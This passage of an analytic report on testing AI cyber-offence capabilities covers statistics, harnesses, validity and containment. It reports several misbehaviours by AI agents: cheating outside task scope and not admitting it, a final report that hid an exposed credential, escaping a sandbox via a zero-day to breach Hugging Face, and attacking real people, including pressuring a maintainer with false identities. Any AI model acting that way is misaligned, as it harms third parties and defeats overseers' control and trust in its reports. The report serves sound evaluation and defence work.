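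The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), which ran four models on 58 chains of programming tasks, first with a minimal harness and then with three alternatives, including OpenAI's Codex. No alternative raised any model's success rate, and the rate fell clearly in five of the twelve comparisons. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a harness for penetration-testing research, similarly notes that leading models do well with minimal harnesses, but that more structure helps smaller models attack several machines.

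These results are compatible if the harness matters most when it lacks something the task requires. A model that cannot reach the target will fail regardless of its skill. Once it has a command line and a way to keep track of its work, a strong model may need little else. Testers could check whether the harness is limiting a score by running the same model with a second harness built by another team. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the lower one reflects the harness more than the model.

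### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. Testers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, and measure how often the model succeeds on it. They then fit a curve that falls as human time rises, and find where it crosses 50% or 80%. A common choice is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls. At the 80% horizon, (*t*/*h*)^*b* equals one quarter. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. Two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

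Comparisons of time horizons also need similar estimates of human time. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls finding a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, whereas Petrov and Volkov had estimated about an hour from that spring's contest data. Peters had relied heavily on Cybench's times, which record the fastest team in a contest. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters accepted that this could have lowered the result.

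In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

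By then, AISI could no longer settle the question with its puzzles. Fitting a curve to locate a horizon requires tasks on which the model starts to fail, but the two new models rarely failed even on the six longest puzzles, despite AISI's deliberately low token limit. The longest puzzle would take an expert only 12 hours.

AISI later published estimates at higher budgets, using a fitting method that accounts for runs cut off by the token limit. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task AISI had described in May, so it relies on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the data. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect results on the six longest tasks, and probably comes from the trend across models.

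The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger study by Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from 2 million to 10 million tokens. At 5.7 months per doubling, that gain equals about ten months of progress, so two careful testers using these different budgets could disagree by that much about how far models had advanced.

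### What ten or twelve runs can establish

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. These are the exact intervals for three of AISI's range results:

| Result | Interval | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 7–65% | The model can finish the range, but may do so rarely or more often than not |
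| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Success is fairly common, but may still be less common than failure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 74–100% | Success is usual, but up to about a quarter of runs might fail |

For 12 of 12, the lower end of the interval is 73.5%, the success rate at which twelve successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time (*p*¹² = 0.025). For 3 of 10, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

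The first two results do not show that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. By Fisher's exact test, equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. If the models' true success rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A full run with Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 80 runs at that price would cost $6,800, which is little compared with the cost of the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy.

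Even a perfect score is uncertain when the sample is small. GPT-6.2 Astra would have needed 72 straight successes to raise the lower end of its interval to 95%. The treatment of unfinished runs also affects the interval. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs give an interval of 72–100%, but counting its interrupted twelfth run as a failure would reduce the lower end to 62%. Leaving that run out seems fair because the fault was in AISI's infrastructure, and readers can judge this only because AISI disclosed the fault.

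These intervals apply to further runs on the same range. They don't show how often the model would succeed on a different network, because all twelve Zero Energy runs used the same design, including the same router mistake. As a sample of networks, the twelve runs amount to one success in one trial, which has an exact interval of 2.5–100%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because AISI didn't choose Zero Energy at random from real companies' networks.

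Repeating runs on one range cannot remove the error that comes from differences between ranges. Suppose a model's average success rate across many ranges is 50%, and its rate on individual ranges varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An estimate of that average from ten runs on one range would have a standard error of about 33 points, and 100 runs would reduce it only to about 30. One run on each of ten ranges would reduce it to about 16. Building ten ranges would cost much more than rerunning one, but a tester who wants to predict success on unfamiliar networks has to test on several.

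AISI has released two tools that help with these problems. HiBayES is a statistical framework that accounts for how results are grouped, such as repeated runs on the same task. Optstop keeps running tests where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough.

### Once in several attempts, or every time

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only about a 0.0006% chance of ten successes. Even a model with a 7% success rate, the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval, would have about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

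Repeated attempts at the same target are rarely independent. On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 took over an average of 31.7% of the machines per attempt, and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. If every machine had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have taken over about 68% at least once. The model evidently took over many of the same machines each time, so extra attempts helped less than they would have under those assumptions.

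Succeeding at least once in several attempts is evidence that a model has an ability. It is the right measure for a danger threshold, or for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target. The success rate of a single attempt is more useful when the target is a manufacturer with a watchful security team, because the first failure might raise the alarm. Succeeding every time matters most when nobody checks the work, as when a defender repairs software or closes alerts on its own.

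AISI's measure of "reach" falls between the first two. It counts a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which excludes most lucky successes. A task that the model solves 10% of the time has an 8% chance of meeting this threshold, compared with 41% if one success were enough. AISI measures reliability separately, as the share of runs that succeed on tasks within reach.

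### What every result should state

AISI set out the conditions of its Mythos Preview puzzle results beside the charts. Models had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. Most older models had ten runs per task on the easier levels, and newer models had five. Without those notes, a reader might have compared scores across levels as though only the difficulty had changed. A published result should include at least the following:

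| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, actions and money per attempt, and whether the score was still rising at the limit |
| Harness | Name, version, tools, memory settings, and any feedback on whether an answer is right |
| Attempts | Number per task, any excluded runs and why, and whether the score is an average, one success in *k*, or success every time |
| Cost per success | Spending on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes |
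| Interval | The confidence interval, and the number of separate tasks or ranges behind it |
| Human help | Every human message that gave the model information, or a statement that there was none |

Telling a model whether its answers are right can raise its score, an effect that is easy to overlook. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, AISI let models submit repeatedly. Further submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. In AISI's puzzles and The Last Ones, models learned whether they had completed the task, which a real attacker might not always know.

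Cost per success can change which model looks most worrying. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If Opus succeeded half the time and DeepSeek 2% of the time, a success would cost $170 with Opus and about $60 with DeepSeek. An attacker who could retry freely might prefer DeepSeek despite its lower success rate. Irregular expects cost per success to fall at first as the token budget rises, because more attempts finish. It then expects the cost to rise as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Testers can save money by choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, but they may need a larger one to find the limit of a model's ability.

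AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That description is reasonable for the models but less convincing for the network, given the router mistake and the disabled protections.

Testers need to measure the effect of human help separately. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that puzzles that defeated both novices and more technical users with 2025 chatbots are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. That comparison changes the model, the harness and the person's role at once. Testers would have to run the same model with the same harness and budget, once alone and once with a novice guiding it, to find out what the person contributes.

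## How can evaluators tell that a success was earned, and keep the test contained?

A precise success rate can still mislead if some successes came from shortcuts. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a completed task conclusively shows that the model has the ability being tested, and so sets a lower bound on what it can do. This holds only if the model used that ability to complete the task. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the model may have lacked time or tools, or may have underperformed on purpose.

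Shortcuts are unusually hard to judge in security because, unlike finding the answer sheet during a maths exam, finding an unintended way into a network may show exactly the skill under test. If a model reaches the manufacturer's designs through a server that the testers forgot to secure, that server might be a flaw in the test or the sort of mistake that real attackers exploit.

### A rule for sorting shortcuts

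Testers can first check whether a run stayed within scope, meaning the systems, methods and outside help that the rules allow. A run that leaves the scope is a breach and doesn't count as a solution, however much skill it took. If the run stayed within scope, testers then have to ask whether the same route could exist on the systems their claim is about. If it could, the success is real, even if nobody planned the route. If the route exists only because of how they built or ran the test, it is a test flaw that they should fix before running the model again.

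Suppose the test is a simulated copy of the manufacturer's network, and the rules allow the model to attack only the machines in it:

| What the model does | Within scope? | Could the route exist at a real company? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a preset password that the designers overlooked on a company server | Yes | Yes | Real success |
| Finds the flag in a file that the testers left on the model's own machine | Yes | No | Test flaw |
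| Breaks into the program that marks the test | No | Not relevant | Breach |

The verdict can depend on which claim the result is meant to support. Zero Energy's router mistake, for example, is a serious flaw if the claim is about breaking in from outside, but matters less if it is about taking over a network from within.

The rule should also list what the model may touch and treat everything else as out of scope, because a list of forbidden actions will always leave something out. Testers must also describe the environment accurately. In one test run by Irregular, the instructions told GPT-5.6 Sol that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real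 people and organisations during cyber tests* adds that, according to OpenAI, the model believed the site was part of the simulation, which would put the fault in the test.

### AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how five models behaved when they had to find flags in simulated environments. AISI defines cheating as going outside the task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The term does not imply that the model meant to deceive. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

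An AI monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning and actions, and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI's post shows the results in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures:

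| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If every model had 475 runs, chance could easily explain the gap between Sol and GPT-5.5, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating and suggests that training methods matter more, but five models from two companies are too few to test that explanation.

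AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If it missed a fifth of them and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 17.6%. Any remaining false alarms would lower that estimate.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for answers. Many of these attempts may have failed, so the rates don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated them. The study therefore gives no reason to lower AISI's earlier scores, though the reviewers may have missed some cases. Cheating also makes results slower to check and can spoil them altogether. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6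 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit to their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to write any, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. A monitor therefore has to examine the model's actions as well as its written output.

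### Checks on the test and the result

Before testing a model, testers can run a reference solution, a worked attack that stays within the rules. This confirms that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. AISI once misconfigured a puzzle, making it impossible to solve. The model kept working on it and eventually tried to reach AISI's testing systems from an outside service. AISI thinks this could have worked against less secure systems. A range with no planted route has no reference solution, but its designers can still check that each service works and that the grader accepts the right proof.

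Testers should also check whether an agent can pass without the skill being tested. For example, they could give an agent everything except a connection to the target. If it still finds the flag, the answer has leaked. Kassianik and colleagues did a similar check by running their investigation test without the logs.

Reading transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody anticipated. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, built a tool that searches its past transcripts for cheating, so it can check old results for a newly discovered shortcut. AISI has released two open-source tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect. Old transcripts are more useful if the testers also recorded how they set up each run. SC Media argues that an evaluator who discovers a set-up error months later should be able to tell each customer whether it affected their runs.

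Repeating a successful run in a rebuilt range, with new flags and passwords, exposes answers that the model remembered or that an earlier run left behind, but not flaws in the range's design, because the rebuilt range will have them too.

Some runs will remain in dispute, and how testers count them can change the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, but reviewers think ten of those successes may have broken the rules. The score is 60% if the ten count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. Leaving them out gives 50 of 90, or 56%, but this assumes that the model would have succeeded by legitimate means on those tasks as often as on the others. Models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, so 56% could be too high. Publishing both 60% and 50% shows readers how much the score depends on the disputed runs.

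### The incidents of July 2026

Some shortcuts took agents outside the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

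In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

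AISI had left the internet open to let the agents download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

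The runs in this incident were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. Confidence intervals like those for AISI's other ranges assume independent runs, and a shared internet connection can break that assumption without anyone noticing.

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, began while OpenAI's agents were taking an internal security test in an isolated environment. They found a zero-day in software that supported the environment, used it to reach the internet, and got into Hugging Face's live systems. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports that they were apparently looking for information that would help them solve or get round the test. Hugging Face found no changes to the models and data it hosts publicly. According to SC Media, it recovered records of about 17,600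 actions by the agents.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs and found three cases in which a model had reached real systems. This rate is far lower than AISI's ten in 122, but AISI's runs combined a hard task with open internet access, whereas Anthropic's review covered many kinds of test. At least two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so testers can't rely on outsiders to alert them.

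### Controls that do not depend on the model

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had tightened its internet access controls, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI then resumed most of the work. The monitoring addresses the clearest failure in July, which was that nobody noticed the incident for three days.

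Clearer instructions would probably not have been enough. In follow-up experiments, AISI repeatedly edited the summary of earlier work given to Mythos 5 to make clear that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, accordingly warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

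In October, American agencies published voluntary guidance, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. It recommends a strict list of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Testers should also place canaries, like those in FrontierCyber, to reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. The guidance also recommends that operators attack their own controls before relying on them, which seems especially important after the Hugging Face incident, where agents escaped through the supporting software. AISI has built a separate benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure whether agents can break out of a test environment.

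### What isolation costs

A real attacker can use the internet to download tools, read about new flaws and contact employees. A model tested without internet access may therefore do worse than it would if a criminal used it with access. An isolated test can still be informative, as Zero Energy was, but it can't show how well a model would exploit a newly published flaw.

Testers can recover much of the lost realism by putting copies of common tools, technical documentation and a recent list of known flaws inside the test environment, and by simulating the manufacturer's suppliers and staff. Diario TI describes a proposal to open access in stages, starting with simulated networks and moving to approved destinations with decoy data. Access to outside systems would come last, in exceptional cases, and would require an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

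Testers can measure how much isolation lowers a model's score. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks offline and 55% with monitored access to a few approved sites. The 15-point gap estimates how much those sites help, and testers could then copy the most useful material into the offline version. Unrestricted access might raise the score further, but testers can't justify measuring that by exposing people who never agreed to take part to the model's attacks.

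### Scoring scope separately from capability

The Hugging Face breach would score zero on the test the agents were taking, but finding a zero-day and breaking into a live company's systems is probably better evidence of attacking ability than most solved puzzles. A criminal would not care about the rules, but a company hiring an AI agent to test its network would, because an agent that attacks a supplier outside the contract could cause harm and legal trouble.

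A single score cannot show both how capable a model is and how often it breaks the rules. If one model solves 70 tasks, ten of them by breaking the rules, and another solves 60 legitimately, deducting the breaches gives both a score of 60. It would be better to report legitimate solutions as the main capability score, list any skills that a breach demonstrated, and give the rate of breaches separately. That rate should distinguish between minor and serious breaches, since looking up an answer online is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

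Testers can measure breaches without endangering anyone. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in entirely simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes another method, in which Anthropic restarted the July incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays show how differently models behave in the same situation, but not how often any of them would get into it. Simulations are also limited because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

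## How could such a suite be shown to measure what it claims?

Even a suite with no leaks, no rule-breaking and narrow intervals needs an argument that its scores apply to the manufacturer's network. The strength of that argument is called validity, a term from educational and psychological testing for the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. A test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. Zero Energy, for example, may support a claim about taking over a network from within but not one about getting in from outside.

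A score can be misleading because the test leaves out part of the ability, as when a "defence" suite contains only patching tasks, or because something other than that ability affects the score. For example, a model that refuses half the attack tasks gets a low score that is weak evidence of its skill.

Few AI benchmarks come with a full argument of this kind. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. The first figure uses a loose standard of evidence, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review covers general AI conferences up to 2024, so newer security benchmarks may do better or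 worse.

### Content: do the tasks match the job?

Two public catalogues offer a starting point, MITRE ATT&CK for claims about attack and the NICE Framework for claims about doing a security job, including a defensive one. The NICE Framework, from the American standards agency NIST, lists the work roles in cybersecurity and the tasks and skills that belong to each.

Hack The Box's range for AI agents measures performance against both, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Matching labels is weak evidence, however, because a designer could attach the ATT&CK label for moving between machines to a puzzle in which the model types one command and a password it already has.

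A better study would remove the labels and give the tasks to a dozen practitioners, including both penetration testers and incident responders. Each would say which technique or role a task belongs to and how often they meet anything like it at work. The study would also compare the suite with the techniques used in a sample of recent intrusions to find any that no task covers, because practitioners who see only the existing tasks can't easily notice what is missing. Zhuo and colleagues found such gaps when they looked for tests of exploit chaining.

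How designers choose tasks also affects what a suite covers. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks used at least some tasks because they were easy to obtain, while 17.1% drew at least some at random from a defined set. In security, flaws in small open-source programs are easy to obtain. A suite built from them could appear to match ATT&CK well but contain nothing like the manufacturer's password server.

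### Process: do transcripts show the intended skill?

A task can look right to a practitioner even though models solve it some other way. *Watching Agents Work*, a study by Koyalwar of the security-tool company ProjectDiscovery, examined this on 54 small web targets. It was presented at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026. The study tested four open-weight models and Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.8, giving them no source code or hints, only a brief instruction to attack the site.

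In half of the successful runs, the model deviated from the solution the designers had intended. Six challenges returned the flag without any exploitation, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase request. In another case, the intended attack was already working when the model found an exposed credential and used it to get the flag. Its final report described a normal solution and did not mention the credential.

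These problems may hardly change the score. Kimi K3, the best of the open-weight models, solved 45 of the 54 challenges, or 83%. If it solved all six faulty ones, removing them would leave 39 of 48, or 81%, but those six successes would be no evidence of skill at exploitation. An unplanned exploit, by contrast, is still evidence that the model can break into websites, though not of skill with one particular type of flaw.

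Failed runs are better evidence of which skill a test measures. Koyalwar read all 54 failed runs by hand. In 46, the model attacked the right flaw but could not finish, and in only one did it fail to find the flaw. In one run, the model worked out the entire attack and then failed because of a formatting mistake in a web form. On AgentCyberRange, by contrast, hints about the location and type of each flaw doubled GPT-5.5's success rate. That benchmark's larger applications probably made the flaws harder to find. Both benchmarks score attacks on web applications, but failures on Koyalwar's targets mostly come from poor execution, while those on AgentCyberRange often come from poor searching. A company that wants a model to find unknown flaws in its own website would therefore learn much more from AgentCyberRange.

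A second reader needs to check Koyalwar's classification. He also tried to separate models that lacked an ability from models that had it but failed to use it in that run, and the results of his two methods differed by a factor of about five. Even trained reviewers differ on such judgements. When pairs of experts in Bean and colleagues' study classified the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Closed models make classification harder because they show only a summary of their reasoning.

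### Structure: do layers and levels measure separate abilities?

A suite that publishes a score for each layer implies that the scores carry different information. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions for this, which go back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, which is convergent validity. They should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. The paper expresses both with a latent factor model, in which abilities that nobody can observe directly produce the scores. A simple version for a security suite would be:

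score of model *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ*G*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*L*ᵢ + error

Here *G* is the model's general ability, *L* is its skill at the layer the test covers, and *a* and *b* show how much each contributes. If *b* is close to zero for every test, the separate layer scores add almost no information to an overall score.

To estimate *b*, testers need at least two kinds of test for each layer. Suppose the suite tests identity and cloud services, each with short puzzles and a section of a range. Scores on the identity puzzles should correlate more strongly with scores on the identity section of the range than with scores on the cloud puzzles. If scores correlate more strongly by format than by layer, the suite is mostly measuring how well a model handles each format.

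Governments already publish scores that assume a single underlying ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* combines results from many tasks into one ability score, using an approach based on item response theory, which estimates ability and task difficulty together. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would have about a 91% chance if it were 400 points stronger. Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on several kinds of task, so the two institutes gave K3 a wider interval. An interval based on the number of tasks would still not account for the possibility that building exploits and attacking networks are different abilities.

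K3's results don't settle which is true. It never ran its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, with 32% against 24% on ExploitBench and step 17 against step 11 on The Last Ones. Both tests rank the models in the same order, as expected if they measure a single ability, but two unrelated tests would also often agree on the order of so few models. Predicting each model's progress on The Last Ones from its ExploitBench score and measuring the errors would be a sharper check.

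### Why a high correlation can mean little

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 across seven models, the number of models in AISI's first comparison on its ranges. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which gives 1.10. The standard error of *z* is 1/√(*n* − 3), or 0.5 for seven models. The 95% interval for *z* is therefore 0.12 to 2.08, which converts back to correlations of 0.12 to 0.97, so the two tests might measure almost the same thing or have very little in common. With 30 models the interval would be 0.62 to 0.90, provided the models were not mostly near-copies of one another.

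The second problem is that newer models tend to be better at everything, and testing more models would not remove it. Among children aged six to twelve, spelling and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Scores on a test of identity attacks could correlate with scores on a test of cloud attacks, or even a test of French, for the same reason.

Suppose each of the two security tests has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability. They would then have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, even if they shared nothing else. The partial correlation removes this common part:

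(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁G*r*₂G) / √((1 − *r*₁G²)(1 − *r*₂G²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and the other two terms are each test's correlation with general ability. An observed correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.28 after the correction. With seven models, the interval runs from −0.69 to 0.89, which is too wide for the comparison to be useful.

*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI considers its doubling times for cyber tasks consistent with those of METR, which found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software engineering. This agreement makes it more likely that the trend is real, but we would also expect it if AISI's cyber tasks largely measured general programming skill.

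Testers could measure general ability with a score from an unrelated field, or compare only models released within a few months of each other. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of the same model, one with extra security training. Koyalwar notes that AI companies have begun to release such versions. If the suite measures security skill in particular, the extra training should raise the model's score on the suite more than its score on a general programming test.

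Correcting for general ability can also remove too much. Koyalwar quotes Anthropic as attributing Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". If general ability is a large part of what makes a model a good attacker, a government deciding how dangerous the model is should keep that ability in the score. The corrected score is for testing a different claim, such as that a company can learn something from the cloud score that it can't learn from the overall score.

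### Known groups: do experts beat novices?

If experienced practitioners do no better on a task than beginners, the task probably measures something other than expertise. A small study can detect a large difference. If 14 of 20 experts and 4 of 20 novices completed a cyber range, a gap at least that large would appear only about 0.4% of the time if the groups were equally good. Testers could learn more by comparing specialists, since penetration testers should do better on the attack tasks and incident responders on the investigation tasks. If the same people led on both, the suite might only be measuring general comfort with computers.

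Human baselines are uncommon, though. Bean and colleagues found one in only 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The human completion times given for cyber ranges, such as 20 hours for The Last Ones, are often estimates of how long an expert would take. Contest data can fill some of the gap but needs careful interpretation. Hack The Box says that people "far outperformed" AI teams on the final multi-step challenges of AI vs Humans. However, the best AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so a comparison between the best human and AI teams can depend on a single challenge.

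A task can also be too hard to show differences in skill between people. In RAND's 2026 trial, almost nobody completed the more difficult attacks, whether or not they had technical experience. An AI agent later solved all of them quickly, so the same attacks were too easy to rank the agents that followed.

### RAND's trial with human participants

AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to measure uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants had access to AI. The participants, some novices and some with technical experience, had up to eight hours for challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems,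 and finding and exploiting flaws. Those with access used models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots.

AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three full attack chains, and most estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started.

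The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If the two skill groups were equally large, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. If 30% of novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 39. RAND would have needed about 110 novices in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker, because the 13-point difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

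Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These figures weren't significant either. If AI helped some slower novices finish, their long times would count in the AI group, while similar novices without AI would not finish and would be left out. Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask three or more further times. The trial therefore measured how much models helped with safeguards on, while AISI's range tests measure what models can do with safeguards off.

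RAND then gave the same challenges to agents, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The researchers wrote plain instructions that required no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the full set cost less than $20. RAND bases its claim about what novices can now do on these results.

The claim is plausible, but the follow-up included no novices. A beginner might choose the wrong target, accept a false report of success, or give up when the software fails to install. In one run, the agent also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target, so the times and costs don't all come from fresh attempts.

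### What the model does and what the person adds

The two RAND studies measured different things. The first measured help to a person, and the second measured what an agent does almost alone. A single trial could measure both if it used the same tasks, time limit and model throughout. These success rates are invented:

| Who attempts the task | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5% | 60% |
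| Person with a chatbot | 20% | 70% |
| Person directing an agent | 85% | 95% |
| Agent without a person | 90% | 90% |

The agent gives the novice 80 points of uplift, but the two together do slightly worse than the agent alone. The expert gains only 35 points but does better with the agent than the agent does alone. Testing the agent by itself would therefore predict the novice's results well but wouldn't measure what the expert adds. The chatbot can't act without a person, so neither a range score nor a puzzle score would directly predict its uplift.

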